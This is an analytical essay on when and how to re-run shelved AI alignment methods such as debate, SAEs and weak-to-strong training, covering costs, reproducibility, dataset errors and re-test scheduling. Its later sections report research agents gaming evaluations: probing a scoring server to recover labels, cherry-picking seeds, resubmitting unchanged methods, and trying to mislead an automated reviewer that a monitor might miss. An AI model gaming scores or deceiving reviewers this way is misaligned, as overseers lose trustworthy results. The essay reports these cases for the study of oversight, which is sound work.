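Each problem takes six model calls, so 500 problems take 3,000. At 2 cents a call, the main run costs $60.

The solution-alone condition takes few resources to run but is easy to forget. Elasky and Nakasako included it in an earlier study and found that it matched or beat debate in nearly every condition. Comparing debate only with consultancy would not have shown this.

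A newer proposer complicates step 3 because it writes better solutions, which changes the judge's task. If 60% of the old solutions were right and 90% of the new ones are, a judge who accepts everything goes from 60% to 90% accuracy without judging any better. The package should therefore include the old proposer's solutions and their labels. Running the test on those solutions shows what a new critic or judge contributes, and running it on new solutions shows how the whole method performs now.

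### What a new model demands from each class of method

How much work a re-run takes depends mostly on whether the method prompts a model, trains it or reads its internals.

| Class | Work for each new model | Access needed | Indicative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting methods, such as debate between existing models | Change the model's name | Ordinary paid access | Up to about $100 for a partial check |
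| Training methods, such as RLHF | Train again, with and without the method | Weights, or a fine-tuning service | About $10 a run for a small model, $90 for a large one |
| Methods that read internals, such as SAEs and probes | Rebuild the tool, then test it | Weights | About $260 for six SAEs on one layer of a small model |

The figure for prompting methods comes from Abbas and colleagues. Their contributors often limited a check to $100 or to 10–20% of the data, which saves money but adds noise and can miss rare, important cases.

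The training figures are rough estimates based on the common rule of thumb that training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens therefore takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in a little over three hours, at a cost of about $10 if we assume $3 an hour. A model with 70 billion parameters would take 29 hours and cost about $90, so training it three times each with the method and the baseline would cost more than $500. Reinforcement learning costs more because the model also has to generate the text it learns from.

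Cost and difficulty affect which versions of a method researchers test. The original proposal for debate was about training, but Elasky and Nakasako knew of no published work that had trained language-model debaters by reinforcement learning against a weak judge. Most evidence on debate therefore concerns the cheaper version, in which models are prompted rather than trained.

For methods that read a model's internals, training the tool may take longer than running the test. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs at six levels of sparsity for each combination of layer, width and design. Training six would take 72 hours at the 12 hours per SAE that Korznikov and colleagues needed. Testing them would take about 13.5 hours more, using the times in the SAEBench paper's table. The paper's text gives 65 minutes per SAE and the table gives 110, a difference equal to the 45 minutes for one test, RAVEL.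 These tools also depend on the surrounding software. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind has described the tooling it needed to save and alter a model's activations in JAX, the programming framework it uses. A team using a different framework would have to replace some of that tooling.

### Retired models and changing software

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) ran debates between AI systems that included two versions of Claude 3.5 from October 2024. Anthropic retired the larger one in October 2025, about half a year after the paper appeared, so outsiders can no longer count on repeating those debates exactly. Companies can also withdraw models with little warning. In March 2023 OpenAI gave less than a week's notice that it would shut off Codex, a code-writing model used in many published papers, and kept it available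 to researchers only after they protested.

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That keeps a future re-run possible in principle, but it doesn't give outside researchers access to a retired model now. A reference model should therefore have public weights, and the team should save its own copy.

Scoring may also depend on a commercial model. SAEBench lists reproducibility among its requirements, yet it uses GPT-4o mini to judge whether people could interpret an SAE's latents. If OpenAI withdraws that model, nobody can calculate this measure the same way.

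Software changes are harder to notice. Arcadia Impact, which then maintained the collection, reported in its 2025 funding proposal, *Inspect Evals*, that an update to a Hugging Face library had stopped some tests from working, and that other updates could change a test's behaviour without anyone noticing. Among the faults the UK AI Security Institute recently fixed in Inspect, blank answer options shifted the letters of the other options, and a limit cut off long replies from Gemini. Either fault could lower a model's score, and fixing it could look like progress in the model. According to the listing for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), one test will not run on the two newest versions of Python because it needs an older library.

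A package can reduce the risk by recording the exact version of every component and storing the components together in a container, a file that reproduces the whole software environment. Running the reference model shows whether the container still works as it did.

### Wrong labels, saturated tasks and leaked answers

BigCodeBench is a set of 1,140 programming tasks, each with tests that decide whether a solution is correct. Elasky and Nakasako found that 171 tasks (15%) had broken tests and 208 (18%) had ambiguous instructions. Their repairs raised judges' accuracy by 20–25 percentage points. Members of the same team later measured a 14-point gain from debate under one prompt, so the condition of the dataset affected accuracy more than the choice of method did.

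If a fraction e of the labels is wrong at random, a perfect judge scores 1 − e, and a true gain of G appears as (1 − 2e)G. With 15% of labels wrong, a perfect judge scores 85% and a 10-point gain appears as 7 points. Real errors are rarely random, however. A broken test usually rejects good solutions, so a judge loses points for accepting them and a critic gains points by objecting to everything.

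In their later work, Elasky and colleagues dropped seven datasets. BigCodeBench and APPS (programming) and OMNI-Math (competition mathematics) had too many wrong labels. ZebraLogic and Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles), ARC-AGI (puzzles with coloured grids) and HumanEval+ (programming) had become saturated, meaning that the models scored as high as the labels allowed. ARC-AGI had been the hard dataset in the earlier study, where both GPT-5-mini debaters found the solution in only 44% of rounds. The team replaced the seven datasets with CodeContests+, ARC-AGI-2 and three collections of olympiad-level mathematics problems, and had to improve the labels in one of those.

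Debate itself helped find some of the defects. When two models argued about a solution, they often disagreed because the problem was ambiguous, which led the team to clean up BigCodeBench. A method that fails to help judges may still be useful for checking test questions.

Test questions can also leak into the data that developers use to train later models. Abbas and colleagues call this a persistent problem and say that researchers have no standard way to share private test sets without the same risk. Leakage hides a method's benefit because the method can't improve on answers the model has already memorized. Suppose a model scores 60% without the method and 70% with it on unfamiliar questions. If the model has memorized the answers to 30% of the test, those scores rise to 72% and 79%, and the gain shrinks from 10 points to 7. In tests of scalable oversight, leakage does the most damage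 when it reaches the judge's training data, because the judge is supposed to need the stronger model's help. Publishing transcripts makes leakage more likely, so a team might release its code openly but share transcripts only on request.

More capable models may also find shortcuts that earn a score without the ability the test is meant to measure. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) looked for such cases in 2,385 recorded runs from 15 tests of AI agents. Where it could compare scores with and without a shortcut, the shortcut had inflated them by 0.45 to 1.00. An older model that never found the shortcut would get an accurate low score, and a newer model that did would seem to have improved greatly. Reading the transcripts can expose this. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how AISI increasingly reads them alongside pass rates, partly because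 software bugs can make a task unsolvable.

### Shared tools and who maintains them

A team that builds on a shared toolkit leaves much of this upkeep to other people. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* introduced the collection with dozens of tests, and UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that it had more than 200 by June 2026. The same announcement lists METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, and Apollo Research among Inspect's users. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* favours a common standard because moving tests into a partner's framework had been painful.

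The collection marks changes that would spoil a comparison. Under the scheme in Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, every test has a number and a letter, such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change could affect scores, and the letter advances when only the commands change. EleutherAI's harness also gives its tasks version numbers. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives a made-up example in which GPT-4o scores 0.909 on version 3 of MLE-Bench, a set of machine learning competitions, and GPT-5 scores 0.955 on version 4. Version 4 gives models more time for each task, so some or all of the improvement could come from the extra time.

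The guide suggests running either the old model on the new version of the test or the new model on the old version. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how to install the old version. For a shelved method, using the old version is closer to a true re-run. But if the update fixed a bug, the old version still has it, so it is better to run both models on the corrected test, which is possible only if the old model still exists.

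Maintenance costs more than many researchers expect. Arcadia Impact asked for funding for 3.0 full-time staff from September to November 2025 but had £53,000, enough for 1.2. It estimated that full staffing would cost £90,000, and individual funders helped cover the difference. With about 90 tests in the collection, £90,000 is roughly £1,000 per test per quarter, although some of that money paid for adding new tests. The software also changes fast. The release listed as UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) came out on September 25, and version 0.30.0 followed on November 23.

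Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the collection and accepts code changes only from pre-approved contributors. It asks authors to keep new tests in their own repositories and list them in a register. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives four requirements for a listing, including fixed versions of any outside data the test uses. This policy keeps the central workload manageable but returns the upkeep to the authors. If a method has been shelved, its authors have already decided to work on something else. It may be more realistic for them to freeze the package once, in a container, and leave repairs to whoever wants to re-run it, perhaps with help from an AI coding agent.

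### A score that stays meaningful as models improve

A package can run without errors on a new model and still produce a misleading score if that score depends on how honest or accurate models happen to be. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues criticize the usual comparison between debate and consultancy on these grounds.

In most earlier experiments, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half of the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that a win for debate then shows little more than that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they hear only the wrong side half of the time. If the consultant chooses its own answer instead, a method can score well just because the model is usually right. They illustrate this with an imagined method called OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the model says. In their trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to school mathematics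 problems more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would beat most real oversight methods while providing no oversight. Its score would also rise as models improved.

Their alternative, the agent score difference (ASD), measures how much a method rewards an AI system for telling the truth. The test runs twice on each question. The AI system argues for the true answer in one run and for a false answer in the other, and each time the judge states how likely that answer is to be correct. In its simplest form,

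ASD = log p(true) − log p(false),

where p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after hearing the system argue for it, and p(false) is the probability it gives to the false answer after hearing the system argue for that. If the judge believes the truthful system with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. If it believes both with probability 0.9, the ASD is zero, because lying pays as well as honesty.

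The experiment used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and a version of the score based on squared errors, which can range from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format. The judge scored 1.24 alone and 1.23 when it read one argument but could not ask questions. Consultancy, in which the judge could ask questions, scored only 0.28–0.37, apparently because the judge was easier to mislead in conversation.

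To estimate how a method would do with stronger models, the benchmark also compares the ASD with how persuasive each AI system was. In debates, the truth had a larger advantage when the systems were more persuasive, but there was no clear trend in consultancy. The estimate is based on only five systems, built from three models.

The accompanying software, SOlib, comes close to a general test package for oversight methods. A researcher writes a new method as a short piece of code, chooses the models and a set of questions with known answers, and runs the same experiment. Its main weakness, which its developers acknowledge, is that it needs models that lie convincingly on request. Recchia and colleagues point out that a model trained to be truthful may argue badly for a false answer. If a newer model is a worse liar, the ASD will rise even though the oversight method is no better. One check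 is to record how often the judge believes the false answer when no opponent challenges it.

Researchers also disagree about whether to assign sides. Elasky and Nakasako didn't, to avoid training models to argue for positions they know are wrong. Julian Michael, who worked on earlier debate experiments, responded to their study by saying that scalable oversight needs tests with a real adversary. A package could include both arrangements with little extra work, since only the instructions to the models differ.

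### Whether a frozen test measures yesterday's problem

The objection to all this preparation is that a test from 2023 may measure a problem that no longer matters. Recchia and colleagues' re-analysis supports this objection. The 2022 result probably depended on people knowing things that the model did not, so we would learn little about overseeing a model that knows more than people do by repeating the experiment. The school mathematics problems in the ASD experiment have a similar limitation. Extra rounds of debate made no difference to the scores, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the problems were too simple. They suggested trying FrontierMath, a much harder set, but in September 2026 Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, declared its hardest tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

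The objection is right that success on an old test doesn't make a method useful now. But if a team changes the questions and the model together, it can't tell which of them changed the result. Keeping a fixed core of old questions and adding a harder set, which the team renews from time to time, deals with both problems, provided that the team reports the two scores separately and runs the old model on the new questions too. In this invented example, each cell gives the baseline score, the score with debate, and the gain:

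| Questions | Old models | New models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed core | 62 → 62 (0) | 95 → 96 (+1) |
| Harder set | 31 → 30 (−1) | 58 → 67 (+9) |

With the core alone, the team would conclude that debate still doesn't help, although the new models had only 5 points of headroom there. On the harder set, the new models gain 9 points from debate. The old models gain nothing on those questions, so difficulty alone can't explain the change.

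A simple rule is to add questions when the headroom falls below twice the smallest gain that would matter. The team should decide in advance where new questions will come from, such as next year's programming contests, so that nobody can choose questions that suit the method. Questions written after the new model's training ended cannot have been in its training data. Each new set needs the same label checks as the first, and these checks are probably the largest recurring cost.

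Some old tests become more useful as models improve. SAEBench includes a test of whether SAEs can remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and this test only works if the model has that knowledge. Gemma 2 2B did well enough on only one of the available question sets, so the others required a stronger model.

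## What a re-run costs and when to do one

With a test package ready, most of the cost of a re-run is people's time. Someone has to set up and run the test, pay for computing, and check that the result is real. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, two invented re-runs might cost this much:

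| | Debate, with a package | A training method, without a package |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time to set up and run | 6 hours, $900 | 160 hours, $24,000 |
| Computing | $60 | $5,000 |
| Checking | 7 hours, $1,050 | 140 hours, $21,000 |
| Total | $2,010 | $50,000 |

Model calls make up 3% of the cost of the debate re-run, so halving their price would save $30, while cutting an hour of staff time would save $150. Re-running the training method costs 25 times as much as the debate re-run, mainly because someone has to spend four weeks rebuilding the experiment. AI agents may now be able to do some of that work.

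### Agents that reproduce published papers

A re-run normally starts by reproducing the old result. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, tested whether agents can do this with 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. For each paper, they chose one result in advance and set a tolerance and a computing budget. Four agents then tried to reproduce it, and a separate language model graded their logs and outputs. The success rate depended heavily on what the papers' authors had released:

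| What the authors released | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% |
| Code and data, no weights | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

Each row covers different papers, so differences between the papers may explain some of the drop. Still, the drop is consistent with a test package making a re-run easier. An earlier human effort did better without the authors' code, reproducing 162 of 255 papers (64%).

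The agents' runs cost $12.21 each, or $66 per success. More computing would probably not have helped much, because failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average. The most common agent error, found in 63 of 400 runs, was rebuilding a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

The cost of checking runs is harder to reduce, because neither the agents' own reports nor the grader is fully reliable. The agents reported 128 successes, but the grader counted 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 and the grader counted only 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four agents, reported 19 and the grader counted 27. Measured against human graders, the grader had an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 would mean that they agreed on every success. An hour of human checking costs 12 times as much as the run.

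The best agents can probably do better than this, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money. They also describe CORE-Bench as effectively saturated. In that older test, agents rerun code that is known to work.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong study

Agents can also look for better versions of a method. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of weak-to-strong generalisation, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The study's measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

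PGR = (S − W) / (C − W),

where W is the weak model's accuracy, C is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and S is its accuracy after training with the weak model's help. If W is 60%, C is 80% and S is 65%, the PGR is 0.25.

The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers:

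- training the strong model on all of the weak model's labels
- training it only on the labels the weak model was confident about
- drawing answers out of the strong model without any labels
- training the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one

The best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. The team then gave the problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, which could share code and findings. The agents reached 0.97 within five days and 800 agent-hours. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

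The human effort was probably not much cheaper. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800 at $150 an hour, so the agents recovered about four times as much of the gap for roughly the same money.

The 0.97 is probably too high, though. The agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods on the test set. Some tried many random seeds and kept whichever scored highest. Others worked out the correct labels for individual questions by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. In a separate mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the weak model. The team disqualified entries like this one, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

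Results on other data are more informative. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic calls that method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues give it a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, well below the best.

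This work shows how much a verdict can depend on effort, though it was not a re-run, since the agents were free to change the methods. Two skilled people who stopped after a week with a result of 0.23 might reasonably have concluded that the problem was out of reach for models of that size. The agents also succeeded in several directions the researchers had expected to fail. Because agents log every failed attempt, they produce much of the material for a decision record as they work.

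### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

In another Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues had agents work on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods for small open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one H200 GPU, a high-end AI processor.

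The study scored each method by the share of headroom it closed, where headroom is the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect score. If a model starts at 0.6 on a test where 1 is perfect and training raises it to 0.8, the method has closed half of the headroom. The study combined results from several tests with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the headroom on one test and none on another would score zero overall.

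The agents made progress on all ten failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an alternative version of the paper, that the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each failure. The best methods closed between 26% of the headroom (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking), and they also helped on tests the agents had never seen.

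Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

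The study also shows that computing is a small part of the cost. The team trained each human idea three times, at 30 minutes a run. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is $4.50 of computing to test an idea that may have taken $1,200 of a researcher's time to write. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run.

The team compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction, and the results were similar. This is some evidence against reviving old ideas by hand, since agents may find something equally good without them. However, the agents in both groups had read a survey of earlier methods, so the comparison can't show that old ideas are useless. When the team removed the survey in a test on sycophancy, the share of headroom closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. That test had only one run of each kind, but it suggests that a clear written account of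 a shelved method may be enough for an agent to use it.

A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 transcripts (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a test's format, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved each proposal. Some transcripts contained more than one kind of cheating. None of the flagged methods are among the study's reported results. However, the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the monitor might catch a smaller share of cheating if they were.

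A check can also miss honest mistakes. The team rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, but each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so the check could miss drops of up to about 11–13 points. In the blog version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that the models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and that every one of those methods passed. The method that closed 96% of the headroom on reward hacking also lowered the model's score on school mathematics by 10 points. The check didn't flag that drop, so a team that adopted the method on its headline score alone wouldn't know about it.

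### Automation needs an objective score

Both studies worked because a computer could score every attempt. Anthropic says it chose weak-to-strong generalisation for this reason, and that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, also expects agents to take over experiments first. He argues that choosing what to measure is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research, and that conceptual work is harder to automate because it lacks a clear signal of progress.

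Shelved methods differ a lot in how easy their results are to check. Debate on programming problems has hidden tests that show whether the judge was right, and a probe for harmful prompts has labelled examples, so agents could re-run either cheaply. Microscope AI, the plan to learn from a model's internals without letting it act, would need people to decide whether they had learned anything true and useful. An agent could produce hundreds of explanations overnight, but checking them might take months. Chen and colleagues also cite the worry that automated research is more dangerous on such problems because flawed human judgement can miss the agents' errors.

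If a method has no objective score, the money may be better spent on creating one than on repeating the old experiment. Later re-runs would then cost less, although people would still need to check that agents hadn't learned to exploit the new score.

### How often to repeat a test

Suppose each re-run costs c dollars and a team does one every T years. It spends c/T a year on testing. Let λ be the yearly chance that the verdict has changed, and L the loss for each year that a revived method goes unnoticed. If the change is equally likely to happen at any point between two re-runs, it goes unnoticed for T/2 years on average. The total yearly cost is then about

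K(T) = c/T + λLT/2.

Testing more often raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + λL/2, to zero gives the best interval:

T = √(2c/(λL)).

For example, suppose that λ is 0.1 and that a working method would save a developer $200,000 a year in human review. The two re-runs from the start of this section then have these intervals:

| Cost of one re-run | Best interval | Total yearly cost |
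|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 5.4 months | $8,900 |
| $50,000 | 2.2 years | $44,700 |

At the best interval, the yearly cost is split evenly between testing and the expected loss from late discovery. If agents cut the cost of a re-run from $2,000 to $500, the best interval would halve to 2.7 months.

Nobody will know λ or L precisely, but the yearly cost is not very sensitive to errors in them. If the true value of λL is four times the estimate, the chosen interval is twice as long as it should be, and the yearly cost is only 25% higher than the minimum. The same calculation works for a method already in use that may have stopped helping, with L as the harm done by each year of continued use.

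The formula doesn't hold if the method will matter only for a limited time, which is possible in a field that changes so fast. Suppose the method will matter for H years and the team tests it once, after t years. The chance that the test finds a change is about λt, and H − t years remain to benefit from it, so the test is worth about λLt(H − t). This value is highest at t = H/2, where it equals λLH²/4. With H = 2 and the same λ and L, that comes to $20,000, which justifies a $2,000 test but not a $50,000 one.

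A test may also miss a real change. If each one detects a change with probability s, there are (1 − s)/s misses on average before the detection, and each adds T years to the delay. The yearly cost becomes

c/T + λLT(1/s − 1/2),

and the best interval is √(c/(λL(1/s − 1/2))). If the $2,000 test catches only half of real changes, the team should run it every 3.1 months, at a total cost of $15,500 a year. A $4,000 test that catches 90% would be due every 6.9 months and would cost $14,000 a year, so here the larger test run less often is the better choice.

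That calculation assumes that each miss is due to chance. If the test misses a change because its questions are saturated or its code has a bug, it will miss it every time, so running the test more often wastes money.

### Calendar dates and capability triggers

Verdicts are more likely to change when a better model appears than at other times, but testing every new model would be wasteful. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests, for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and a typical leader stays on top for about seven weeks.

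A team that repeated the $2,000 test every seven weeks would have a total yearly cost of about $16,200, nearly twice the minimum. For the $50,000 test, the total would be about $373,000, more than eight times the minimum. These figures count only new leaders, which are a minority of releases.

Many releases also improve little on earlier models. GPT-5.1 scored 149.8 on the index in November 2025, no better than the 150.0 GPT-5 scored in August. GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out between March and May 2026 and scored within one point of each other, while the uncertainty range on each score was about 10 points wide. A shelved method that failed on one of these three would probably have failed on the other two, unless it depended on something the index doesn't measure.

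A team can instead wait for a set rise in capability. Epoch AI calculates that the top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the 5.4-month interval corresponds to a rise of about 6 points and the 2.2-year interval to about 31. Unlike a calendar date, a trigger based on points adjusts automatically if progress speeds up or stalls.

Outside researchers whose method needs access to a model's weights should decide when to re-run it based on open-weight models. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by about four months and 8 points on average, according to Epoch AI. Developers of closed models can use their own models instead of waiting for open-weight ones to catch up.

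A general index is still only a rough guide to any one method. If debate failed because the judge couldn't follow a technical argument, the trigger should be the judge's score on following such arguments. The condition in the decision record should name that ability where possible. It also makes sense to set a regular date, perhaps every two years, in case the team chose the wrong trigger.

### Testing in stages

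Most new models won't change a verdict, so a team can save a lot by ruling them out cheaply. For the debate package, the process might look like this:

1. Check the ability that the method depends on. The team plants errors in 50 programs and sees whether the critic can find them and whether the judge can tell a valid criticism from an invalid one.
2. Run the method and its baseline on a small sample of the problems.
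3. Run the full test, with all the baselines and human checks.

Suppose a full test costs $50,000 and catches 90% of real changes. Run alone, it has a minimum total cost of about $49,400 a year, with λ and L as before. Now put a $200 ability check and a $3,000 small run in front of it. If 30% of models pass the ability check and a third of those also pass the small run, the average cost of a round is

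$200 + 0.3 × $3,000 + 0.1 × $50,000 = $6,100.

Each extra stage can wrongly reject a model. If each of the three stages catches 90% of real changes, the whole process catches 73%. But the rounds are so much cheaper that the team can run one about every seven months and still lower the yearly cost to about $20,600, less than half the cost of running the full test alone.

Wen and colleagues found something similar when they designed their agents. A fixed workflow that took every idea from plan to full training did worse than letting the agents choose their own steps. The agents chose to test an idea's main assumption with quick, small experiments, and committed to full training only if it held.

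In the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4, the method relied on the untrained model having a fairly clear preference between two replies, but on Anthropic's production data those preferences were too weak to correct the labels. An ability check that measured the strength of these preferences on a few hundred examples could have exposed the problem before any training. The researchers suspect that a different way of asking would have revealed stronger preferences.

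For tests with a numerical score, Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9. A score near zero may mean the model lacks the necessary ability, and a score near 1 leaves too little room for improvement. The exact limits are a matter of judgement, but checking them takes almost no effort.

A small run has to check results against a known number as well as show that the code works. In the study by Salunkhe and colleagues, agents had tried a scaled-down version first in 45 of 73 successful runs (62%), but also in 148 of 299 failed ones (49%). When successful agents had to rebuild a method, they typically checked the rebuilt part against a number in the paper before spending much on computing. In a re-run, stored results from a reference model can provide that number.

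### Forecasting a capability floor from smaller models

A team can try to predict when a method will start to work by testing it now on models of several sizes. It measures each model's general ability without the method, plots the method gain against that ability, and extends the line to the point where the gain becomes positive. Here is an invented example:

| Ability score without the method | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
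|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method gain | −7 | −5 | −3 | −1 |

The gain rises by 2 points for every 10 points of ability, so on a linear trend the gain would reach zero at an ability score of 65. If the best available models improve by 10 points a year, the method might begin to help about six months after a model scores 60.

The forecast is much less certain than it looks. If each gain has a margin of error of ±4 points, the 95% interval for the crossing runs from 53 to beyond the top of the scale. Reducing the margin to ±1 narrows the interval to about 61–71, but takes roughly 16 times as many questions. With a small budget, it is usually better to treat such a forecast as a rough guide to when to re-test.

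Even a precisely measured trend may not hold on larger models. The methods in Chen and colleagues' study kept their benefits on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used, which is encouraging for short extrapolations. But the weak-to-strong method that failed on Claude Sonnet 4 had been developed on a model with 4 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues also report that ideas involving reinforcement learning or learning from examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models, and they suspect these ideas might work on more capable ones. A team that tested only on small models might shelve them too early.

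### When the trend reverses

The best-known warning about extrapolating from small models comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one task, hindsight neglect, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5 is a bad one even if the player happens to win. But in all the worked examples in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose, so a model can match the examples by looking only at the outcome.

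*Agentic Large Language Models* describes how the smallest models scored near chance on this task, with accuracy falling below chance at around 10²² arithmetic operations of training. One explanation is that larger models are better at picking up the misleading pattern and more confident in following it. Someone who tested only the smallest models would have seen guessing and had no reason to expect a decline. After testing slightly larger ones, they might have expected accuracy to keep falling, but later work found U-shaped curves on some inverse scaling tasks, where accuracy fell and then recovered as models grew.

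*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of the contest's tasks, varying how long each model reasoned. Accuracy mostly stayed flat or rose with longer reasoning. This is only indirect evidence that newer models have overcome the problem, because the experiment varied the amount of reasoning, not model size. The paper also introduced new tasks on which longer reasoning made models less accurate, so the general phenomenon has not gone away.

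Newer studies still find that larger models do worse than smaller ones on some questions, though only a small share. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), models with at most 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion on 115 of 1,485 problems (7.7%). On those problems, the small models averaged 66.1% and the large ones 41.5%. This gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the problems were selected for the small models' better scores.

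*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) looked for the same effect in models that handle both images and text. Overall scores mostly rose with size, but the study found 375 cases in which a larger model did worse than a smaller one from the same family on a particular kind of task. In 87% of the affected pairs of model family and task, accuracy went up and down as models grew instead of falling steadily. Some of these cases may be noise, since a few tasks had as few as 20 questions. Even so, two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend on a narrow task, and most tests of alignment methods are narrow.

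*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines cases in which a strong model becomes confidently wrong on exactly the examples its weak supervisor can't judge. These errors matter for safety, and they could become more common as models grow even while average accuracy rises. A team that tests a method across model sizes should therefore report them separately.

A team that tests several small models should also test at least one close to the frontier, even if the run has to be short. One result from a near-frontier model is often more useful than several more from small models.

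## Telling a changed verdict from a changed experiment

When a re-run contradicts an old result, the newer model is only one possible explanation. Researchers rarely repeat an old experiment exactly. They rewrite the prompts, replace saturated datasets and choose a better metric, usually for good reasons, and any of these changes can turn a negative result into a positive one. Debate is a good example because largely the same team published a mostly negative result in February 2026 and a mostly positive one in May.

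### Debate from 2018 to 2024

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. They argued that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, so the honest side should have an advantage even when the judge could not have found the answer alone. In their experiments, debaters revealed information about an image to help a limited judge classify it.

The next experiments used people and long reading passages. In 2022, one or two turns of argument did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read the passage and the judge could not. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a study of training on an AI judge's ratings, adds that debate had this advantage with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4. By 2024, AI debaters could also help a judge who could not see the passage, and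 they helped more when researchers optimised them to be persuasive. Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, so some of it probably came from debaters quoting evidence rather than from better checking.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) moved on to mathematics, coding, logic and images, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers randomly assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer. When the debaters had no private information, debate had mixed results compared with a judge answering alone. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than earlier work had suggested.

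A fair verdict at the end of 2024 was that debate helps when the debaters can see something the judge can't, and may not help otherwise. But each study had changed several things at once, including who debated, who judged, and what the judge could read.

### February 2026: debate loses

Elasky and Nakasako tested the harder case, in which the judge sees the whole problem. In one format, two models each proposed a solution and debated the two solutions. In the other, one model proposed a solution and another criticised it. All the models chose their own positions, and the judge could rule that both were right or both were wrong. Each format had a matching consultancy version without any interaction.

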